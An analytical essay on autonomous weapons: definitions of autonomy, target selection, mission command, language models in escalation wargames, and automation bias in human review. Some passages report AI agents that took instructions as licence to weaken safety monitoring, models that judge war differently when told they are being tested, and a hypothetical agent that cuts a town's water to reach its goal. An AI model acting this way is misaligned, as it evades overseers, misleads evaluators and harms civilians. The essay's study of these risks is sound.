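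Bellaby, in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the software. Restrictions in their code keep autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents, but machine learning is complex enough to give the impression that they make their own decisions. Bellaby thinks this impression is harmful because it creates the illusion that the human operators are protected from responsibility. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, object to the term "killer robot" for a similar reason. It suggests a machine that intends to kill, and perhaps is even aware of that intention, whereas nobody calls a missile that kills someone a "killer missile".

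*Warfare* adds a hypothetical fourth category, "a loop of its own", to humans in, on and out of the loop. A weapon in this category would be an exception because it would select and engage targets and also have something like moral agency. For example, it might debate the merits of an action with logical reasoning, or seem to express free will. *Warfare* says that no such weapon exists, and doubts that even artificial general intelligence would qualify.

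However, the examples are easier to meet than the category itself. The guns, munitions and drones known to attack by themselves do not debate their actions before they fire, but language models can already produce a reasoned debate about almost any action, and "seeming" to have free will is not hard. A weapon could meet both examples and still have nothing at stake in the outcome and no way to answer for it.

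Both sides of the political dispute accept that weapons lack moral agency. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the weapon is a tool and that humans must remain legally and morally responsible for what it does. Enemark concludes that governments should keep moral decisions away from AI. In its 2018 paper *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise treats human agency and intent in decisions to use force as a central ethical reason to limit autonomy. Because both sides accept that weapons lack moral agency, this point can't settle their dispute. They disagree about how close to the attack, and in how much detail, a person has to exercise the judgement that the machine lacks.

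### Definitions that require more than selecting and engaging

Some governments and scholars define autonomous weapons as having a higher kind of autonomy. In *On the Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Koniar (2024) separates definitions based on the relation between human and machine from those based on how complex the machine's decisions are, and doubts that either could be the basis for regulation. The American and Red Cross definitions are of the first kind. Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard" view, and call definitions that require further abilities "demanding".

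Britain's definition of autonomy was the best known of the demanding ones. In a statement to UN experts in 2016, Britain described a system that understands what a commander intends to do and, perhaps more importantly, why. Such a system would not "merely follow a pattern of rules within defined parameters". A doctrine publication of 2017 shortened this to a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* cites a British definition from 2011 that already used this phrase, and says the phrase implies a machine with some degree of self-awareness.

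By that measure no existing weapon is autonomous. Phalanx does not understand what the captain wants, and neither the Harpy nor the drone at the petrol station understood why its target mattered. Britain could therefore say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, without giving anything up. The campaign group Article 36, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, complained in 2018 that such statements could look progressive while placing no constraint on increasingly autonomous weapons. Enemark urged the government to move towards the American and Red Cross wording. According to Lundgren and Wood, British doctrine of 2022 replaced the 2017 text with a softer definition that is still narrower than the standard view.

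China's position paper of 2018 lists five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The weapon is lethal, no human intervenes while it carries out its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five, Phalanx does not qualify, because its crew can switch it off. Neither does the Harpy, which attacks only radars and does not learn. The existing weapon that comes closest is the ordinary anti-personnel mine, which has the first four characteristics but does not learn.

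Indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful, so banning weapons that fit this description would prohibit very little. China told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. The Chinese military's 2011 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard also reproduce, was much wider. It covered weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, and a drone with image recognition could easily meet it.

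Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions before they wrote their own. They reject the British approach because they think it describes machines that do not exist and diverts attention from those that do. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a given goal in a changing environment, without direct intervention by another agent. An internal state is the system's configuration at one moment, such as the values inside a neural network. The agent "may also" be able to change the rules by which it moves from one state to another, which amounts to learning. People deploy it to exert physical force, and it can identify, select or attack a target without help.

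This excludes mines, which pursue no goal and explode because someone steps on them. Phalanx probably qualifies, because it keeps correcting its own aim. The Harpy probably does too, although a strict reader might say that it reacts to a radar signal much as a mine reacts to a footstep.

| Definition | What it requires beyond selecting and engaging | Mine | Phalanx | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
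| Red Cross | Nothing | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Changing its own internal states to reach a given goal | Not autonomous | Probably autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| China, 2018 | No way to stop it, indiscriminate effect, learning in use | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Britain, 2017 | Understanding higher-level intent | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

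None of these four definitions requires a weapon to choose its own goals, so a government could adopt any of them and still hold that autonomous weapons pursue goals set by people. The machine in the British doctrine would show a good deal of initiative in how it carried out a commander's intent, but the commander would still decide that intent. Taddeo and Blanchard likewise refer to a "given" goal.

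### The dispute over Taddeo and Blanchard's definition

Lundgren and Wood take Taddeo and Blanchard's definition as the best-developed demanding one and attack nearly every phrase in it.

They first object to the term "artificial agent". An agent, they argue, is something that can take responsibility for genuine choices, so under this term autonomous weapons would exist only in science fiction. They add that a human clone might count as an artificial agent, though this doesn't seem a serious problem for arms control. The original article contains a decent reply. Taddeo and Blanchard take the word from computer science, where an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. They say they want a technical definition precisely to avoid treating these systems as people.

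The complaints about purpose and force are stronger. If an autonomous weapon is something people deploy to exert force, an armed drone sent only to look around stops being an autonomous weapon for that flight, and becomes one again when its controllers switch it to attack. A driverless car that an insurgent rams into the gates of a base would become an autonomous weapon during that attack. Lundgren and Wood would also include electronic and cyber attacks, which the requirement of physical force rules out.

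Their most serious objection is that the definition settles the debate in advance. International law requires states to review new weapons, and nobody can properly test a weapon that keeps rewriting itself after launch, because it could become a different weapon from the one that passed. If autonomous weapons are defined as machines that do this, they are illegal by definition.

That would be decisive if the definition required learning, but it says only that the weapon "may also" be able to change its own rules, and Taddeo and Blanchard state that rule-based and learning systems both qualify. The charge still has some force against their explanation of the definition, which is less careful. It describes an agent that does have some ability to change its rules, as though the option were a requirement, and Lundgren and Wood say that the pair's later work relies on it.

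Lundgren and Wood are also dissatisfied with the standard view. They think it is too broad for most purposes, since it would cover combat dogs, bats carrying incendiary devices (an American project in the Second World War) and perhaps a chatbot that picks out foreign users and posts propaganda to them. It also seems to exclude a weapon that has temporarily broken down. They propose a base definition close to the American one, limited to machines and to how they behave when working properly. Lawyers or engineers could then add details, such as which functions are autonomous or whether the weapon targets people. For autonomous systems in general, their base definition refers to a goal, task or mission "set by a human deployer", so the step about aims is true by stipulation, as it is with Floridi's definition of AI.

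### When nobody picked the target

A much harder objection concerns the particular attack. The Harpy's operator decided that the munition should attack radars of a certain kind, but something other than a person on the attacking side determined which radar it would destroy and when.

Ganascia and colleagues describe the change well, though they are sceptical of calls for a ban. For centuries a soldier aimed at a target and then fired. With an autonomous weapon, the target is an abstract symbol that a rule designates in advance. Horowitz and Scharre report the legal worry that if such a weapon fails and hits the wrong thing, the human controller "did not choose the specific targets engaged".

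Horowitz and Scharre also offer the beginnings of an answer. People have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody could call back a stone after launching it. Humans control defensive guns like Phalanx by setting their rules of engagement, deciding when to activate them, and watching so they can switch them off. The catapult is a fair example against the demand Horowitz and Scharre were answering, which was that commanders have full awareness of the target area.

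The argument works less well for the Harpy. A catapult's crew may not know who is behind the wall, but they chose the wall, whereas the Harpy's operator chose only a large area and a description of the target. Among older weapons, the Harpy most resembles the mine, which is a real precedent but not a reassuring one. A mine's user also leaves it to later events to determine the victim.

A will is a more useful comparison, because whether the executor makes a choice depends on how much the will leaves open. Suppose a man leaves his house to whichever grandchild is oldest when he dies. Neither he nor the executor, who only reads birth certificates, has picked the grandchild. If he leaves it to the most deserving grandchild, the executor has to judge who that is, and the rest of the family will reasonably say that the executor chose.

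A Harpy checking a signal against a frequency range is like the executor with the birth certificates. The operator's rule and the enemy's decision to transmit determine whether it attacks, and the machine contributes almost nothing of its own. A drone that scores camera images for "military vehicle" is closer to the executor who has to judge merit. Nobody wrote the rule its network uses to recognise one, so in doubtful cases the network's own sorting determines what gets hit, even though the network has no grasp of what a military vehicle is for.

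Bode and Huelss describe something like this when they write that agency is spread between people and machines, and that decisive parts of it are probably beyond human reasoning. Although "agency" may be too strong a word for a score of 0.87, their point counts against the claim that the weapon merely carries out a human decision, because the attack depends partly on something no human decided or could easily reconstruct.

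The argument also fails to account for false alarms. Its last step assumes that a weapon either carries out its user's decision or originates one of its own. The drone does neither when it attacks a tractor that it has scored as a missile launcher, because the user decided to attack launchers and the drone hasn't originated a decision to attack tractors. The *Yugiri*'s Phalanx gun is a different case. It did carry out its instructions, since the American aircraft passed every test the engineers had written, but those instructions were inadequate.

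### Which conclusions survive

The argument's steps about activation and aims hold for every weapon whose workings are publicly known, because a person switched it on and people gave it its purpose. American doctrine now mentions AI that "initiates actions", but a machine can initiate actions within a task without having chosen the task. A machine that activated itself or took up a new aim would be a counterexample, but there is no good evidence that one is in service.

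People set limits on the area, the duration and the kind of target, and the text that the UN expert group agreed in September 2026 also refers to operators who set target parameters. But with image recognition, people define exactly what fits the target profile only indirectly, through examples.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "a decision" means. Israel's formula that humans always decide is right about the decision to use force against a kind of target in a certain place, which the weapon only carries out. But it is misleading about the decision to attack a particular vehicle with particular people beside it, because often no person made that decision, and the machine did not make one in any morally serious sense either.

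The argument also doesn't show how much control people have over a weapon. Its premises are equally true of a drone whose operator approves each shot, a drone that nobody can recall, and a torpedo. A commander who is told that a weapon lacks initiative knows that it won't choose its own war, but still doesn't know whether it will hit a civilian bus.

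## Can AI weapons go beyond what they were ordered to do?

Armies train junior officers to act without orders when they have to, but few commanders want a weapon that does the same.

### What mission command asks of a subordinate

Mission command means giving subordinates an aim and letting them decide how to reach it. In the American version, according to Breaking Defense (2019), leaders make the aim very clear and allow a good deal of leeway in the method. Junior leaders need that leeway to improvise because intelligence is never entirely accurate, conditions change, and contact with headquarters often fails.

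Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to seize a bridge by noon so that the brigade can cross a river. When she arrives, the enemy has blown up the bridge and her radio is dead. Following the order literally would no longer help the brigade cross. Under mission command, she should recognize this and look for another way across. She must also keep to the limits that still apply. The captain's aim does not entitle her to shell a village on the far bank or start a separate battle that draws in the brigade's reserves.

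The imaginary drone that hunts missile launchers can do none of this. If a ceasefire begins while it is out of radio contact, it keeps searching, because nothing in its program represents the purpose of the attack. Engineers could write a rule for ceasefires, but not for every way an order can go out of date.

### Why some scholars think AI cannot command

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* that it is dangerously wrong to predict that AI will make or assist command decisions. Machine learning relies on induction, which draws general patterns from many past cases. War, they say, requires abduction, which is reasoning from incomplete clues to the best explanation. In their view neither can replace the other, so more data will not solve the problem.

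The difference shows when the lieutenant finds a second bridge a kilometre upstream, intact and unguarded. If the enemy had abandoned most of the unguarded bridges on record, induction would favour crossing. But she has to ask why the enemy has just destroyed one bridge and left the other standing. He may have run out of explosives, or he may have mined the second bridge and be watching from the trees. She can't settle the question from past bridges, especially since the enemy also knows what usually happens.

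Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue more modestly in *Prediction and Judgment* that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, according to a Georgia Tech article on their work. Prediction would give the odds that the second bridge is mined. Judgment means choosing how to act in line with goals and values, such as deciding whether crossing by noon is worth the risk to thirty soldiers on the bridge. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, but both may be lacking in war.

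Their reasoning holds no matter how good the predictions become, as long as machines supply only predictions. Hunter and Bowen's claim is about what machine learning cannot do in principle, so future systems could more easily disprove it.

### What AI agents could do by late 2026

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that receives a goal in ordinary words and takes a series of steps towards it. By late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When a program crashes, an agent can propose a cause, test it, and try another if the test fails. This is close enough to abduction that it seems wrong to say AI can never do it. A system that learns by induction may still reason in other ways once it has learned.

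This doesn't show that an agent could replace the lieutenant, because a software agent can repeat its test in seconds and has no enemy trying to trap it. AI has been less impressive in wargames. League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a set of Napoleonic games with AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* France invaded Russia in 1812 in every game, whatever the state of play. They connect this with research in which language models recite familiar answers when they should be reasoning about changed conditions. An officer with that habit would fail exactly when her orders no longer fit the situation.

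Language models also complicate Goldfarb and Lindsay's division, because they produce judgments as readily as predictions. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, and the average score was 20.7. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one added sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. The average fell to 7.3, and every model's score dropped.

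The extra sentence also changed the models' priorities. The chance of success had been the biggest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with the sentence added, civilian victims mattered most for 12. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less, as the relative weight on civilian victims barely changed across all the models. Chupilkin's scenarios were bare, with no numbers behind "low" and "high", so they are weak evidence of how a model would perform in a real crisis. The result is still awkward for anyone who wants to delegate judgment, because mission command depends on trusting a subordinate to judge the same way when nobody is watching.

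In June 2026 the Pentagon announced an "interoperable network of AI agents" meant to give commanders better information faster, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, which is roughly the division of labour Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would suggest.

The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes a person initiating actions in current practice and foresees systems in which AI initiates them while a person monitors. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Anthropic, one of the department's suppliers, had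 fallen out with it over whether AI was reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The doctrine is evidence of what planners want, but it does not show that any AI agent can yet take over from a human officer.

Even an agent that only advises could weaken mission command. The Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the possibility that commanders at every level will consult AI before each decision, which would centralise command again in an imperfect model. A hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas a hundred lieutenants would make different ones. Repeated testing would not necessarily reveal the mistake. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer even after a hundred weighings.

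### Three routes to an attack nobody wanted

An autonomous weapon can misapply its target profile and raise a false alarm. A drone might mistake a tractor for a missile launcher, and in 2003 a Patriot battery mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. This kind of error requires no initiative beyond starting an attack. Given the same sensor data, the weapon would normally repeat the error, which makes it easier for engineers to study and correct.

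**Learning after deployment.** Most image-recognition systems stop learning before anyone uses them. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, then engineers freeze those numbers and test the result. A weapon that kept learning would continue to adjust its numbers in the field. Suppose the launcher-hunting drone returns to base after each strike, and its software counts any large explosion as a success. After a week of hitting launchers parked beside fuel lorries, it might identify fuel lorries as launchers. Nobody would have changed its orders and no part would have broken, but its target profile would no longer be the one people approved.

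Critics say that a weapon that rewrites itself could not pass legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state party to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Lundgren and Wood's objection to such weapons rests on this article and on Article 51, which prohibits attacks with weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. If nobody can predict what a weapon will do, its users might be unable to do either.

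This is a strong argument against a weapon that relearns what to attack. Lundgren and Wood extend it to any weapon that can change its own internal states. That is too broad, because it would include Phalanx, which changes stored values whenever it corrects its aim. A drone could also learn the local wind without changing its target profile, and a reviewer could test whether that learning can affect the profile. The list from the chair of the UN expert group makes a similar distinction by ruling out significant changes to a weapon's own mission parameters. Another option is to collect data in flight, retrain at base, and review each new version before it flies, though armies at war will resent the delay.

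A general-purpose agent can read its instructions too broadly, because they are given in ordinary language, which always leaves gaps. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. These were software agents, not weapons.

The risk for armies comes from connecting similar agents to weapons, or to the systems that assign weapons their tasks. Suppose an agent, instead of the lieutenant, has the job of getting the brigade across the river by noon. It might close a dam upstream to lower the river, and so cut off a town's water. Nobody ordered or forbade this, and the brigade would get across. The agent would be pursuing the aim it was given, but by a means its commander would have refused. Mission command gives the lieutenant the same freedom to choose the means. Armies can accept that because she shares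 her captain's training, knows a good deal about what he would never allow, and can face a court martial.

Legal review would be difficult here as well, even with a frozen model. An agent's behaviour depends on the messages, notes and results it takes in as it works, and testers cannot try all of them in advance. Chupilkin's experiment suggests that a system may also behave differently if it is told it is being tested.

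### Could opposing machines start a fight that nobody ordered?

Two weapons that both follow their instructions can produce a result that neither side intended. Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with unmanned boats. The first navy's boats fire a warning burst at anything that comes within a kilometre. The second navy's boats return fire at the source of any shots and summon the nearest boats to help. A current carries one of the second navy's boats within a kilometre of an enemy boat, which fires a warning burst, and the drifting boat shoots back. Its reinforcements then come within a kilometre of several other enemy boats, which also open fire. Within a minute or two a dozen boats are firing, before commanders on either side have had time to intervene.

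Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, because each action was intended but its effect on the other side was not. Accidental escalation begins with something nobody intended, such as a faulty sensor. People call a very fast escalation of either kind a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" in which automated trading has sent share prices plunging within minutes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists the speed of autonomous weapons among the ways people expect AI to make crises less stable.

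In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, described an exploratory wargame with autonomous systems in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. That is worrying, because a government that hands control to its machines to look determined also gives up time to change its mind. RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation.

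A single exploratory game can show that players find a path to escalation believable, but not how likely it is. A clash involving a dozen boats is also far from a war, and governments would still decide whether to go on fighting. But they would be deciding after boats had been sunk, and they could not be certain that the other side's actions were unintended. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes one remedy, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning.

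### Language models in simulated crises

In a newer group of experiments, language models act as leaders or advisers and don't control weapons. Researchers put the models in charge of imaginary governments, or ask them what a real government should do, and record how far they escalate.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random rule occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more drastic one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident.

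At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases the accident rule had raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. The models never picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models, but under a deadline it crossed the nuclear threshold in every game and won 75% of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the effect of a deadline is hard to separate completely from the effect of the scenario.

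League and Dawson suspect that the games are responsible for much of this. In their own trial, AI players representing two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute set their own agendas and wrote their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then gave that side an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in both its goals and its freeform moves, so they cannot say which difference mattered. If they are right about goals, the models escalated because people had given them something to win, which is closer to the case of the agent closing the dam than to a machine pursuing its own ambitions.

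In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, with different countries in the deciding role. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but actual use in less than 2%.

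Repetition could account for a good part of the gap between that result and Payne's 95%, because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The rest of the gap may come from the different models, the deadlines and the pressure of an opponent who hits back.

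The inconsistency of the models' answers in the benchmark is more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on such advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear options also made up 31% of answers when the model was advising North Korea but 10% when it was advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Single multiple-choice questions are a crude stand-in for a crisis, and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison.

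The same sensitivity gives users some control. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt an earlier wargame in which eight AI-run nations interacted for 14 days. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each setting ten times. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero cut the score by 48%.

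Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, particularly as the game did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a government that conceded everything would have scored very well. Some escalation also remained on the last day under every setting.

Few of these studies show whether people would do better. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Those models are now old. According to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), systematic comparisons with human decisions in realistic simulations are still scarce.

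### Which kinds of initiative exist so far

Weapons that start attacks without a further order have been in service for decades. Mission command also expects subordinates to recognise when their orders have gone out of date and do what their commander would have wanted. Software agents show part of this initiative when they change their plan to reach a goal, but there is no good public evidence of a weapon that shows all of it. Ukraine's target-lock drones instead keep following the pilot's last instruction after contact is lost.

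No weapon known to be in service chooses its own aims. The AI players in League and Dawson's first two rounds set their own agendas, but only because the game's design allowed it. A weapon with a fixed aim could still go beyond its orders if it were free to choose its means, even while working towards what its commander asked for.

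## How much control does human approval give?

With a human in the loop, a weapon or an AI agent that misreads its target or its orders can't act until a person agrees. This approval step could prevent most of the dangers described above, but how much control the person has depends on how many of the machine's mistakes they catch.

### What a reviewer has to catch

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors, 70 wrong attacks go ahead. If they catch 90%, 10 do. Both cases have a human in the loop for every attack, and the written procedures might be identical.

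Careful review only helps with errors that the reviewer can see. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors come from out-of-date records, and the reviewer's screen shows those same records. A reviewer who catches 90% of the other 60 errors still misses 6 of them, along with all 40 that come from the records, which leaves 46 wrong attacks. A second reviewer looking at the same screen would also miss those 40.

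| Invented case | Proposals | Wrong proposals | Share of errors caught | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Hurried review | 1,000 | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Careful review | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Careful review, 40 errors invisible on screen | 1,000 | 100 | 54% | 46 |
| Careful review, ten times as many proposals | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

In the last row, the careful reviewers approved as many wrong attacks as the unit with no review carried out, because the software gave them ten times as many proposed attacks to review.

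A reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine, such as a fresh photograph or a call to someone who knows the area. Even that may not be enough if the software has already narrowed the choice. AI can reduce a commander's options before the commander is aware that anyone has made a choice, according to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks.

Reviewers also need time. One person can review 1,000 proposals in less than six hours at 20 seconds each, but needs 500 hours at half an hour each. Reviewers also need the standing to refuse, because people will refuse less often if every refusal means extra paperwork and an argument with a superior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort.

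Finally, a reviewer has to know what kinds of mistakes the machine makes. For example, someone who knows that the software confuses tractors with missile launchers will look closely at any proposed target parked on a farm.

### Experiments on deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it reliable.

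*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participant could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinion was random. Participants did not know how the robot worked, but it had told them it could be wrong.

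In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell to 53.8%, from 72.1% for first answers overall. In the second, with 423 people online, they changed it in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference, since people changed their answers about two-thirds of the time even when a plain machine disagreed by text box.

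These results should not be read as predictions about soldiers. Holbrook and colleagues used students and members of the public, and say that their task does not resemble real military identification. Participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, and nobody told them whether they had been right in earlier rounds. In the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to it would have been sensible if that had been true, so their error was to believe in the robot's ability without any evidence.

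*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger test with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

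People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. That matters for an army that gives its operators a short course and a new system. But a changed answer isn't always a mistake. The average participant got only about half of the practice rounds right, so many had good reason to want help.

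### Do soldiers defer less?

In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

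Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also calculated the rates for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences between the groups, and got 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the public responded almost the same way to tested and untested advisers. Training may explain the differences between cadets and the public, but the study can't show that it does, because West Point also selects its students and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

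Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high, because the 516 trials it is based on seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet sensibly kept it. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice in total.

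*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, gives better evidence of aversion. The team built a replica of a real military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the team found no automation bias, and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing. The experiment is the closest to real targeting, but it measured how willing people were to approve strikes, not how many wrong targets they would catch.

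*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian study, measured whether trainee officers made right or wrong decisions about when to shoot. The officers watched short films of a person approaching a friendly soldier and chose to shoot or hold fire. Some films carried labels like those an AI would produce, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. Neither kind of label significantly affected the decisions of the 54 participants in the first round or of 27 others who watched blurred versions.

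But the trainees also made many mistakes of their own. In one set of clear films, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when the person filmed carried a rifle and 32% when the person carried an oddly shaped camera. Correct labels did not measurably help, but the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect.

The experiments suggest that people defer most when they cannot check for themselves. They deferred to the robot in most cases when they had only a memory of an image, but seldom switched to wrong advice when they could compare the aircraft with a guide. The groups and tasks differed too much to prove this, but it fits the Israeli finding that detail changed how people treated the software. This tendency to defer is also a problem for systems that combine thousands of pieces of intelligence, because a reviewer can hardly check those by looking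 at a picture.

Experts also sometimes abandon a correct judgment for a machine's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue images with help from an AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold, and in 38 of those they had been right before. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger.

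People also defer to human advisers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. They then asked the cadets how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in a fictional war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

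### The Black Hawks, and the case for certifying the weapon

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when they met two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller in an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but a different controller in the same aircraft was talking to the fighters, and the information never reached the pilots. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

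People sometimes override a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result. People were in the loop at every step, and no AI misled anyone.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, uses the Black Hawk case in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) to argue against relying on the operator. She writes that people in combat have too little time and too much incomplete information, and that stress makes them ignore evidence. In her view, letting such a person make the final decision falls far short of meaningful human control.

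Cummings would put human control earlier, in two kinds of certification. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. Engineers would have to certify that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than people could in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield. She thinks armies would have a duty to use a weapon that passed certification.

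This is the best argument against treating approval as the standard of safety, because it compares the machine with real pilots rather than ideal ones. But Cummings herself wrote that engineers did not know how to predict when image recognition would fail, and she thought that weapons relying on it to find moving targets fell far short of the standard. Recognition software has improved since 2019 but still makes many errors. Any certificate would also have to name the surroundings in which the weapon passed its tests.

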